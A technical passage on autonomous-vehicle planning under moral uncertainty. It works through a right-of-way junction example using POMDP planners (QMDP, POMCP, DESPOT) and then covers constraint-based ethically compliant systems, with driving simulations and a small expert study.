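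Suppose instead that the companion is right with probability $r$, whichever view is true. If the answer is "cake", the agent's probability that killing is right falls from 0.5 to $1-r$. Baking is worth $r$ and killing $3(1-r)$, so the agent bakes only if $r$ is above 0.75. With a companion who is right 70% of the time, the agent kills three people whatever the answer, so asking is worthless.

For right of way, a designer could estimate such a figure by comparing drivers' behaviour with camera records and the law. When the hidden standard is an owner's preference about an object, the designer can check an earlier answer against the owner's later choices. The designer has no independent record of moral truth to compare people's answers with, because any list of correct answers would also come from human judgement.

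Armstrong sets the issue aside in his paper by defining a moral fact as only a fact that the agent's program treats as relevant to its morality. $P(C(u)\mid w)$ describes the program and doesn't imply that $u$ is right. He allows the agent to stay uncertain even after it has collected all the morally relevant information. *Cake, or death!* notes that some moral realists, who believe moral truths don't depend on anyone's opinion, would drop the $C$ and let the state of the world directly determine what is right.

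A realist who thinks that careful human judgement tends to be correct has a reason to set $r$ high but no way to measure it. Someone who thinks that people would give the same answers whatever the moral truth was should set $r$ to 0.5, and then no number of answers would change the agent's belief. A designer who wants to check $r$ against data has to define the hidden variable more modestly, for example as what the people affected would endorse after discussing the case.

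## Choosing actions under uncertainty about right of way

In the junction example, the expected reward for going depends on the car's belief $b$ that right of way is "mine":

$$10b-50(1-b)=60b-50$$

Yielding is worth 0, so going is better only if $b$ is above 5/6, about 0.833. The car starts with $b = 0.5$. Seeing the other car slow once raises $b$ to 0.727, and seeing it slow a second time raises it to 0.877, so the car needs both observations before going is the better choice.

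### Solving the junction example

The standard way to find the best plan is to work backwards from the last decision. At each belief, the car compares the actions by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the beliefs that could follow:

$$V^*(b)=\max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s}b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{\omega}P(\omega\mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,\omega})\Big]$$

Here $b_{a,\omega}$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $\omega$, and $\gamma$ is 1. After two looks the car can only go or yield, so the calculation starts with the values of those two actions. They determine the value of a second look, which then determines the value of the first.

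| What the car has seen | Belief in "mine" | Go | Yield | Look | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing twice | 0.877 | 2.60 | 0 | not available | Go |
| One of each | 0.432 | −24.05 | 0 | not available | Yield |
| Keeping speed twice | 0.075 | −45.47 | 0 | not available | Yield |
| Slowing once | 0.727 | −6.36 | 0 | 1.48 | Look |
| Keeping speed once | 0.222 | −36.67 | 0 | −0.25 | Yield |
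| Nothing yet | 0.5 | −20 | 0 | 0.5625 | Look |

For example, a car that has seen the other car slow once has a 0.664 chance of seeing it slow again, so a second look is worth 0.664 × 2.60 − 0.25 = 1.48. If the first car has instead seen the other keep its speed, no second look can raise its belief above 5/6, so the 0.25 would be wasted.

The best plan is to look, yield if the other car keeps its speed, look again if it slows, and go only if it slows both times. This plan has an expected value of 0.5625, compared with 0 for yielding immediately.

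The first look is useful only because it makes the second possible. If the car could look only once, no result would justify going, so it should yield immediately. A planner that considers only one look at a time would therefore never look.

The plan is also sensitive to the penalty for taking the other driver's turn. If the penalty is $L$ instead of 50, the plan is worth $2.8125-0.045L$, which falls to 0 at $L=62.5$. If a designer thinks the wrong deserves a penalty of 65, the car will always yield here.

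### QMDP

Larger problems need approximations, and one of the simplest is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. It first solves the ordinary MDP, in which the agent can see the state. It then averages the resulting action values over the belief:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a)=\sum_{s}b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

$Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally with full knowledge of the state. QMDP therefore accounts for the present uncertainty but assumes that all of it will vanish after the next step.

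At the junction, QMDP assigns the first look a value of −0.25 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.75, because it assumes that right of way will be known afterwards. The true value is 0.5625. If the other car then keeps its speed, QMDP assigns another look a value of −0.25 + 0.222 × 10 = 1.97, so its policy is to look again, although the result cannot affect the decision. The policy always looks twice and goes only if the other car slows both times. Its average reward is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

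That loss is small, and QMDP takes the other driver's turn no more often than the best plan does. The underlying mistake is more serious. QMDP would accept as large a penalty for a blind wait, which reveals nothing, as for a look, because the value of each is calculated as if the uncertainty will disappear afterwards. If a look had a penalty of 0.25 and a blind wait 0.20, QMDP would choose the wait. If only blind waits were available and there were no limit on them, the car would wait at the junction forever.

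QMDP also makes the car look when the penalty for looking is too high. The best plan uses 1.55 looks on average, so looking is worthwhile only if the penalty per look is less than 0.95/1.55 = 0.61. At a penalty of 1, the car should yield at once, but under QMDP it would still look twice and lose 1.05 per encounter.

### POMCP

Tree-search planners avoid QMDP's assumption by simulating what the agent would observe and how it would respond. They plan online, which means they search for a good action from the current belief, take it, observe the result and search again.

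Silver and Veness presented the best-known of these, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Its search tree has a node for each history of actions and observations, such as "look, slowing, look". Each simulation works as follows.

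1. POMCP draws a state from the current belief. At the start of the junction example, half of the simulations have right of way as "mine" and half as "theirs".
2. While the simulation is inside the tree, POMCP picks the action with the highest value of

$$V(ha)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

where $V(ha)$ is the average reward so far from taking action $a$ after history $h$, and $N$ counts visits. The second term is a bonus for actions that POMCP has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its size.

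3. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, POMCP adds it and plays out the rest with a simple policy, often random actions.
4. It adds the total reward to the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

The exploration bonus matters at the junction. If the car looks once and then acts at random, it often goes when it shouldn't, so the first look appears to have a value of about −10.3, compared with 0 for yielding. POMCP has to keep trying the look anyway until the tree contains the right response to each observation. With a small $c$ and little time, it would settle on yielding.

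POMCP uses the same simulator to update its belief, which it stores as sample states called particles. After a real look shows slowing, POMCP draws a particle, simulates a look and keeps the particle only if the simulated look also shows slowing. It needs about 1,818 draws to collect 1,000 particles, about 727 of which are "mine", which matches Bayes' rule.

Silver and Veness prove that the estimated values converge to the optimal ones when the number of steps is finite, $c$ is suitable and the belief is correct. But convergence can take a very long time. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) note in *DESPOT* that POMCP can be too greedy and that its worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials. Even a perfect search can choose a bad plan if its model is wrong. For example, if the other driver always repeats the first behaviour, the plan worth 0.5625 in the model loses 3.89.

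### DESPOT

Ye and colleagues' planner, DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree), limits the size of the search by fixing the random events in advance. It draws $K$ scenarios from the current belief. Each consists of a starting state and a string of random numbers that determines what will happen under any sequence of actions. In one scenario at the junction, the other car might have right of way, slow down on the first look and keep its speed on the second.

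The tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in some scenario. With 10 actions, 10 possible observations and a depth of 5, a full tree has about $10^{10}$ nodes, while a DESPOT with 500 scenarios has about $5\times10^7$. The planner evaluates each plan against all the scenarios together. A plan can go in the "mine" scenarios and yield in the "theirs" scenarios only if their observations differ, so the planner avoids QMDP's mistake.

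In practice DESPOT builds the tree gradually. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on each node's value and explores where the gap between them is large. When time runs out, it uses the best plan found so far. Ye and colleagues tested it on problems with up to $10^{56}$ states and on a self-driving golf cart moving among pedestrians.

Using few scenarios risks overfitting, and at the junction the morally important cases are the most likely to be missing. Drivers who have priority but slow on both looks make up only 4.5% of encounters, so the chance that 32 scenarios include none of them is $0.955^{32}$, about 23%. In such a sample, going ahead after seeing the other driver slow twice appears to carry no risk. A sample of 500 scenarios almost always includes at least one such driver.

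To limit overfitting, DESPOT maximises

$$\hat V_{\pi}(b)-\lambda|\pi|$$

where $\hat V_\pi(b)$ is the plan's average reward across the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of decision points in the plan, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each one. Wherever the plan stops, a default policy takes over. If the default at the junction is to yield, the best plan needs three decision points (look, look, go), so it beats the default only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5625/3 = 0.1875. The default is therefore partly a moral choice, since it determines what the car does when it has too few samples or too little time.

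### Continuous observations

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) is an early application of POMDPs to junctions. It models crossing an intersection without signals when other drivers' behaviour is uncertain, and solves the problem with a form of POMCP. In simulation, the resulting policy was safer and more efficient than a simple threshold rule.

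Progressive widening caps the number of branches at each node so that POMCP can handle continuous quantities. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) identifies a problem with this method. Suppose a look returned the other car's exact speed instead of just "slowing" or "keeping speed". No two simulations would produce exactly the same speed, so each simulated observation would lead to a node containing a single particle. A single particle specifies who has right of way, so the planner would wrongly assume, as QMDP does, that one look is enough to find out.

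Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that a modified version of the algorithm converges to the QMDP values. Their experiments show similar behaviour in the unmodified version and in DESPOT. To avoid this, they give each node many particles, weighted by how probable the observation is in each particle's state. At the junction, grouping speeds into "slowing" and "keeping speed" would also work, but would lose some information.

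Using a POMDP as the model doesn't guarantee that a planner values information correctly. A simple test is to give the planner a choice between looking and waiting without observing, with the same penalty for each, and check that it chooses to look.

### A test at uncontrolled intersections

*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, by Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, compares these planners on its POMDP, in which arrival order and pedestrians are hidden. The reward function penalises collisions and unsafe manoeuvres and favours efficient passage.

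The test used 60 synthetic scenarios at four-way intersections, each lasting 12 steps, with up to three other vehicles. Sensor noise had a standard deviation of one metre, and recorded arrival times could be wrong by one step. Some scenarios included blocked views or slippery roads. About a third of all the scenarios were deliberately difficult, with more simultaneous arrivals, drivers running stop signs and pedestrians stepping out.

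The baseline was a rule-based planner that gave priority to pedestrians, then to earlier arrivals, and broke ties in favour of the car on the right. It also checked for conflicts when turning left. POMCP ran 150 simulations to a depth of six steps, and DESPOT used 32 particles and a depth of four.

| | Rule-based | QMDP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 61.7% | 93.3% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
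| Correct actions | 61.7% | 78.3% | 73.8% | 76.7% |
| Other drivers' intentions predicted correctly | 84.3% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Flow efficiency | 40.0% | 35.0% | 42.3% | 35.0% |
| Seconds per decision | 0.0203 | 0.0204 | 0.0218 | 0.0222 |

Tiwari and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their text and table disagree in several places. POMCP's collision-free rate is about 97.5% in the text and 98.9% in the table, and neither corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 60. In the text, POMCP takes 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per decision and the rule-based planner and QMDP take only 0.001 to 0.002, but in the table all four methods take about 0.02 seconds. The table also gives the fraction of steps in which POMCP met its deadline as 1.024, which is impossible.

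The most important discrepancy is in the rule-based planner's accuracy at predicting intentions, which is below 60% in the text but 84.3% in the table. If the table is right, all four planners predicted other drivers' intentions about equally well, and the POMDP planners were safer because they handled the remaining uncertainty better. If the text is right, the rule-based planner may have crashed mainly because it predicted badly, and a better predictor might have removed much of the difference in safety.

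The rule-based planner did much worse than the others, with 23 collisions in 60 runs against 4 for QMDP and DESPOT. POMCP differed from those two by only about three runs, which is too few to rank them. QMDP probably did well because a car waiting at an intersection sees more of the traffic anyway, so misjudging the value of looking does little harm.

None of these measures counts how often the car took another driver's turn without a collision. The share of correct actions comes closest, but it counts going when the car should yield the same as yielding when it should go.

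### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners are much faster, but they still tend to leave out right of way. *HyPlan* (2025) combines learning with POMDP planning to avoid collisions. Its hidden variables include each road user's goal, and in its model everyone else moves straight towards their goal.

*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) returns to QMDP because the method is easy to run in parallel. QMDP assumes that uncertainty vanishes after the first action, so the planner can solve each possible future separately. The Vec-QMDP planner samples 64 futures, considers nine manoeuvres over eight seconds, and reaches its best results with 14 milliseconds of planning. On the nuPlan driving benchmark, it scored 99.36 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 98.74 for a parallel version of DESPOT. On a harder set of scenes, the scores were 96.76 and 96.32.

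Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the QMDP approximation preserves safety. The comparison alone can't establish that, because their planner also built its search tree about 155 times as fast, and the extra searching may have made up for the approximation. They acknowledge that QMDP cannot fully represent deliberate information gathering. On a standard test of information gathering, their planner scored higher than DESPOT after they added a reward for reducing uncertainty.

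A reward of this kind would make the car at the junction prefer looking to waiting without looking. But it would also reward the car for looking again after seeing the other car keep its speed, even though nothing it could learn would change its decision.

### Complexity and moral guarantees

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) states more precisely how hard exact planning is. With a finite number of steps, solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with problem size. Researchers widely believe that such problems have no efficient general solution. With an infinite number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

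Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) point out in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that an optimal policy may be infinitely large, and that finding the best policy is still intractable when the search is restricted to policies of a fixed finite size. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating the optimum is hard.

In the junction example, the number of plans grows quickly with the number of looks allowed. After the last look there are two choices, go or yield. With one look left there are 2 + 2² = 6 plans, because the car can go, yield, or look and choose a response to each of the two results. With two looks left there are 2 + 6² = 38. Four looks would give 2,090,918 plans, and five would give more than four trillion. Working backwards avoids listing them all, but the number of histories to consider still doubles with every look.

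Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is right if "perfect" means finding the best action in every situation that a POMDP can describe. However, the results concern worst cases and don't show that any particular junction is hard. Stenseke also notes that following a stored moral rule takes almost no computation, but only if the machine correctly recognises the situation the rule applies to. A simple rule like "yield to whoever has priority" therefore doesn't solve the problem for a car that doesn't know who has priority.

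Approximation also weakens the guarantees a designer can give. Ye and colleagues prove that if DESPOT samples enough scenarios, then with high probability its plan has an average reward nearly as high as that of any good plan that is small enough. This does not directly limit how often the car wrongs someone.

At the junction, yielding at once is worth 0.5625 points less than the best plan, a gap of under 1% of the 60-point range of the rewards. A planner guaranteed to come within one point of the optimum could therefore return either plan, even though the best plan takes the other driver's turn in 4.5% of encounters and yielding at once never does. A designer who cares about that difference has to set a separate limit on how often the car takes the other driver's turn.

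### When gathering information does harm

The 0.25 penalty for looking accounts for a little lost time. In real traffic, cars often edge forward to get more information from the other driver's reaction, but this presses that driver to brake. If the other driver has priority, edging forward alone may count as failing to give way under the Vienna treaty.

Suppose each look presses the other driver, and pressing a driver who has priority carries an extra penalty $m$. Right of way is "theirs" half the time, and in those cases the car looks 1.3 times on average under the best plan. The plan's value therefore falls by $0.65m$, and drops below 0 once $m$ exceeds about 0.87. If pressing a driver who has priority is only a fiftieth as bad as taking that driver's turn, $m$ equals 1 and the car should yield without looking.

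QMDP would handle this badly. With $m=1$, it still assigns the first look a value of 4.25, and it would press the other driver twice in every encounter.

Pressing also makes the other driver's slowing weaker evidence about right of way, because drivers slow when a car edges out in front of them, whoever has priority. Suppose they slow with probability 0.95 if right of way is "mine" and 0.9 if it is "theirs". Seeing a driver slow then raises the belief in "mine" from 0.5 to only 0.514. If the designer kept the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, which describe drivers whom nobody is pressing, the belief would wrongly reach 0.877 after the car saw the driver slow twice, and the car would go. It would take the other driver's turn in 0.5 × 0.9² = 40.5% of encounters. Most of these would pass without a collision because the other driver had already braked, so an engineer who counted only crashes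 might think the planner was working well.

A designer should therefore model passive looking and edging forward as separate actions, each with its own observation probabilities and penalties. A better camera or a map of priority rules can sometimes supply the same information as edging forward without imposing on other road users.

Stenseke raises a related concern that reinforcement learning can be dangerous where some actions have catastrophic consequences, because it relies on trial and error. POMCP and DESPOT try out actions in simulation, which harms nobody. But someone still has to find out how real drivers react to a car edging forward, and experiments on public roads would put pressure on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

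### When the other driver responds

In the junction example, the other driver's behaviour doesn't depend on what the automated car does. Jin and colleagues make a similar simplification. Their planner predicts other road users' paths before it searches, and during the search those users follow the predicted paths whatever the car does. The predictions change in the next planning cycle, but within a single search the planner cannot represent that pulling out would force someone to brake. Their reported safety scores come from tests in which other road users replay recorded movements, so the scores don't reflect such reactions either.

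Modelling the other driver's response more accurately can make the car behave worse if the reward is incomplete. Suppose the other driver brakes in time with probability 0.95 when the car takes their turn, and the designer applies the −50 only to collisions and gives +10 for every safe crossing. Going when right of way is "theirs" is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so the car should go even when it is certain that the other driver has priority, relying on that driver to brake. To prevent this, the designer needs a separate penalty of more than 7 for taking the turn, whether or not anyone brakes.

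The opposite problem arises if both cars run the same software and each slows down while it looks. Each car then detects the other slowing, whichever has priority, and after two looks each has a belief of 0.877 that right of way is "mine". Both go and they collide, even though the plan is optimal against human drivers who slow with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3.

A model for this situation has to include both decision-makers. In a decentralized POMDP, several agents act at once, each on its own observations, and together they affect a shared state. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) uses one for an intersection without signals, where several connected automated cars may have to decide at the same time, each with possibly incomplete information about the traffic. Cars that can exchange messages could compare arrival times and agree on who has priority before either moves. A human driver in an older car cannot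 exchange messages, so the automated car still has to infer right of way from that driver's behaviour.

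## Writing moral requirements as constraints on a policy

Designers who don't want a planner to trade a moral requirement against reward can make the requirement a condition that every acceptable policy must meet. The planner then maximises task reward among the policies that meet it.

The method is easiest to follow when nothing is hidden. Suppose a sign at the junction shows the car who has right of way, so it has no reason to look. The reward now covers only the task, with +10 for crossing safely, −50 for a collision and 0 for yielding. If right of way is "mine", the other driver always waits, so going is worth 10. If it is "theirs", going is still worth 7, because the other driver brakes in time with probability 0.95, as in the earlier example. A planner with this reward always goes and averages 8.5 per encounter.

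### Problems with putting morality in the reward

A separate penalty $L$ for taking the other driver's turn works only if it is large enough. If $L$ is 6.9, the car takes the other driver's turn every time, and if $L$ is 7.1, it never does. No value of $L$ reliably makes the car take the turn only some of the time, because at exactly 7 both choices have equal value and the designer cannot control which one the car makes.

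Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons to keep moral requirements out of the reward. The first is this kind of sensitivity. In a complicated model, a small change to the numbers can cause large changes in behaviour that are hard to predict. The second is that a single reward needs a common unit for things that may not have one, such as a minute's delay and a risk to a pedestrian. Once the designer has added them together, nobody can tell from the total how much weight each had.

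Governors are another option, but Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor considers only the immediate action. It might let a car turn into a narrow lane because the turn itself is harmless, even though every way out of the lane breaks a rule. A planner that applies the moral test to whole policies can avoid entering the lane. An earlier method by Kasenberg and Scheutz also plans ahead, but it assigns numerical weights to both the task and the norms, so it cannot guarantee that the machine will follow the norms.

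### Task model, ethical context and moral principle

The task model of an ethically compliant autonomous system is deliberately amoral and contains things like a map and travel times. The ethical context might include the information that speeding is sometimes acceptable on a highway but never near a school. With the moral principle written as $\rho$, the planner solves

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi)$$

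where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies. The solution is the optimal moral policy, $\pi^*_\rho$. Without the condition, the planner would find the optimal amoral policy, $\pi^*$. The largest difference between their values in any state is the price of morality:

$$\psi=\lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho}-V^{\pi^*}\rVert_\infty$$

Suppose the principle at the junction is never to go when right of way is "theirs". The best moral policy is worth 10 when right of way is "mine" and 0 when it is "theirs", while the amoral policy is worth 10 and 7 in the same states. The price of morality is the largest difference between the two, which is 7, although the average loss per encounter is 3.5. Nashed and colleagues prefer the largest difference because an average can hide a state in which the requirement has an unusually large effect.

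A system is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its principle. Suppose a second principle required the car to cross without yielding in at least 60% of encounters. A policy could satisfy either principle alone but not both, because the car has right of way in only half of its encounters. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that designers could perhaps settle conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to pass every stakeholder's test. But each added test can rule out more policies and, as in this example, may leave none.

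*Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (2024) warns that an agent's constraints may conflict with one another or with its task, and that planning often cannot satisfy them all. Svegliato and colleagues advise developers of an unrealizable system to reconsider its moral implications, and to change the task model or the ethical context only if they judge the change safe. The hypothetical retrospection in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* avoids the problem by ranking policies, so there is always a least objectionable one.

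Morality.js, a software library by Svegliato and colleagues, also separates the task from the ethics. In the example on the library's npm page, *morality*, one object describes a robot's grid world and another lists three forbidden cells.

### Constraints on occupancy measures

Svegliato and colleagues find the optimal moral policy with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the occupancy measures $\mu(s,a)$, each of which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent takes $a$ in $s$ now and again two steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the count is $1 + 0.9^2 = 1.81$.

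If $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the programme for an ordinary MDP is

$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s',\qquad\mu(s,a)\ge0$$

The equation keeps the counts consistent. The agent acts in state $s'$ as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. To recover the policy, the planner divides each count by the total for its state:

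$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}$$

Each encounter at the junction ends after one action, so the counts are simply shares of encounters. The counts for "go" and "yield" add up to 0.5 when right of way is "mine" and to 0.5 when it is "theirs". The planner maximises

$$10\,\mu(\text{mine},\text{go})+7\,\mu(\text{theirs},\text{go})$$

Svegliato and colleagues argue that any moral principle can become a condition on these counts. If the condition is linear, ordinary linear programming still solves the problem. They give three examples, each a simplified ethical theory.

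The simplest is a set $F$ of forbidden states, which they base on divine command theory, the view that an action is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. For every state $s$, action $a$ and forbidden state $f$, the condition is

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0$$

Any action that could lead to a forbidden state must therefore have a count of zero. At the junction, the designer could forbid a state called "crossed out of turn", which the car enters only by going when right of way is "theirs". Forbidding "collision" might make the task impossible, because the car could never cross if even a rightful crossing had a one-in-a-million chance of a collision.

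The version based on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which can conflict and can outweigh one another, is more flexible. Each duty $\delta$ has a penalty $\phi(\delta,s')$ for neglecting it in state $s'$, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')\le\tau$$

$\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties that the agent neglects in $s'$. Suppose taking the other driver's turn has a penalty of 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1. The car can then take that turn in 10% of all encounters, or 20% of those where the other driver has priority. Each violation gains the car 7 points, so it will use the whole allowance, choosing at random when to do so.

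For virtue ethics, which asks what a virtuous person would do, the context is a set of demonstrations by a moral exemplar. Let $\alpha(s,a)$ be 1 if some demonstration includes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The condition is

$$\mu(s,a)\le\alpha(s,a)$$

The table applies all three methods to the junction.

| Requirement | Goes when right of way is "theirs" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
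| None | Always | 8.5 |
| Forbidden state: crossed out of turn | Never | 5 |
| Penalty of 1 for taking the turn, tolerance 0.1 | 20% of the time | 5.7 |
| Exemplar who follows the law | Never | 5 |
| Exemplar who always yields | Never | 0 |
| Exemplar seen only when right of way is "mine" | No policy passes | none |

The last exemplar never faced a driver with priority and so demonstrated no action for states where right of way is "theirs", which means that even yielding violates the condition. Designers who use demonstrations therefore have to collect them for every state the car might reach.

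The conditions on the counts do not match the principles exactly. The paper defines Ross-style penalties as undiscounted sums, but the constraint uses discounted counts. With $\gamma=0.9$, a violation ten steps into a drive uses about 35% as much of the tolerance as an immediate one. The exemplar condition, as printed, also limits each demonstrated action to a discounted count of 1. A car that has parked at its destination repeats the action "stay" indefinitely and can exceed that limit, so an implementation would need a higher one for demonstrated actions.

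The principle covers every state, but the forbidden-state condition only restricts actions in states the car is expected to reach. If the car is never expected to reach a state, all of that state's counts are zero, so the condition holds automatically and the programme specifies no action there. If the model is wrong and the car does reach that state, its next action will not have been checked.

Constraints still involve trade-offs between morality and the task. A designer who sets a tolerance of 0.1 decides how many violations the car may commit to cross faster, much as a designer who sets a penalty decides how heavily a violation counts against the reward. The tolerance is easier to interpret, because a person can understand "at most one encounter in ten" without knowing how the rest of the reward works.

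### Driving simulations

Svegliato and colleagues tested these three types of constraint on a simulated car that drives between places in a small city. City streets, county roads and highways have speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road the car meets light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then chooses a speed 10 miles per hour below the limit, at the limit or 10 above it. The reward depends only on travel time.

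The forbidden states are "hazardous" states, in which the car is speeding, and "inconsiderate" states, in which it drives at the limit among heavy pedestrian traffic. The duties are smooth operation and careful operation. The car neglects the first by driving slowly in light traffic and the second by entering a hazardous or inconsiderate state. Neglecting careful operation has the higher penalty. "Cautious" exemplars drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, and "proactive" exemplars avoid highways and crowded places such as the school and the college.

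The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the amoral policy's value for three trips.

| Constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazardous states | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| No hazardous or inconsiderate states | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
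| Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Much of this price comes from obeying the speed limit, because the amoral car speeds on every road. Banning hazardous states alone accounts for about 70% of the price of banning both kinds. The highest price, 94.43%, comes mostly from the long detour around highways and crowded places.

Two rows are identical, although one uses forbidden states and the other uses exemplars, because the fastest permissible way to drive in both cases is at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. How much the constraint slows the car therefore depends more on what designers put in the ethical context than on which theory the constraint is named after.

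The penalty budget can distribute risk unfairly, which the percentages do not show. With a tolerance of 9, the car concentrates its violations on the first road of the trip, where it sometimes speeds in light traffic and drives at the limit in heavy traffic. The people on that road bear the extra risk because the budget limits only the expected total. A designer who objects to this could set a separate tolerance for each road.

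The car in these simulations observes pedestrian traffic directly. If its camera mistook heavy traffic for light 10% of the time, the car would drive at the speed limit among heavy traffic on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of roads, even though the probability of this under its model is zero. Svegliato and colleagues say that the system is only as good as the accuracy of its decision-making model, ethical framework and ethical context. They also want manufacturers to document what the ethics leaves out. For example, the manufacturer of a car that allows for pedestrians but not wildlife should say so in the user manual.

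### A study of seven experts

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts, who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics, to program a set of moral requirements. The car could speed in light traffic or drive at the limit in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did the task once by changing the reward and once by specifying duties, penalties and a tolerance, in random order.

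All the policies that used duties met the requirements and were as fast as possible. Most of those that used rewards failed, either by breaking the rules too often or by driving more slowly than necessary. The average development time was 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with rewards.

The difference in policy quality is fairly convincing, even with seven people. The participants knew MDPs well, and most still got the reward version wrong. The random order also makes practice a less likely explanation. The development times are weaker evidence because the paper gives only the averages. The total difference across seven people is 7 × 21 = 147 minutes, so one participant who took about two and a half hours longer could account for all of it.

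The task also suited the duty method. "At most once on average" translates directly into a penalty of 1 and a tolerance of 1, whereas someone changing the reward has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error. A requirement such as "treat speeding as twice as bad as being a minute late" would have suited the reward method better. The study measures how well experts implement requirements written by others. It does not test whether they would choose good ones, which Svegliato and colleagues leave to separate deliberation.

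### Including other people's welfare

Forbidden states, duties and demonstrations all concern the agent's own conduct. Under many ethical theories, the agent must also consider how its actions affect others. Nashed and colleagues extend the method to these theories by adding a moral community, the set of agents whose interests count morally.

Nashed and colleagues call a system inclusive if its ethical context models every member of the moral community, selective if it models only some, and exclusive if it models none. An exclusive system can still affect who benefits. For example, a duty to stay in lane protects other motorists but may neglect cyclists and construction workers. Listing people explicitly makes it harder for a designer to forget them, but the label still depends on whom the designer counts as part of the moral community. For simplicity, Nashed and colleagues' example counts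 only other motorists, so a system can be inclusive without modelling pedestrians.

For each member $i$ of the community, the context contains a set of possible states $s_i$ and a value $V_i(s_i)$ for each. For the Golden Rule and act utilitarianism, it also has two kinds of probability:

- The correspondence function $p_i(s_i\mid s)$ is the probability that person $i$ is in state $s_i$ when the agent is in state $s$. If the agent is at the front of the left lane, for example, nobody else can be there.
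- The impact function $f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')$ is the probability that person $i$ moves from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. If the agent merges, the driver behind it moves up one place.

From these, the planner calculates the person's expected value now and after the agent takes action $a$:

$$\hat V_i(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s_i\mid s)\,V_i(s_i)$$

$$\check V_i^{a}(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s_i\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{s_i'}f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')\,V_i(s_i')$$

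The Golden Rule principle requires that no action lower anyone's expected value by more than $\tau$:

$$\hat V_i(s)-\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } i$$

The act-utilitarian principle requires the chosen action to come within $\tau$ of the best available total:

$$\sum_i\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_i\check V_i^{a}(s)-\tau$$

Suppose an automated car with priority is approaching a point where two lanes become one, and a driver in the other lane wants to merge. That driver is at the front of the queue with probability 0.7 and second with probability 0.3. For the driver, being at the front is worth −2, being second is worth −4 and having merged is worth 0. The driver's expected value is therefore 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−4) = −2.6. If the car lets one vehicle in, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. If the car continues, the driver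 stays in the same place and the expected value remains −2.6.

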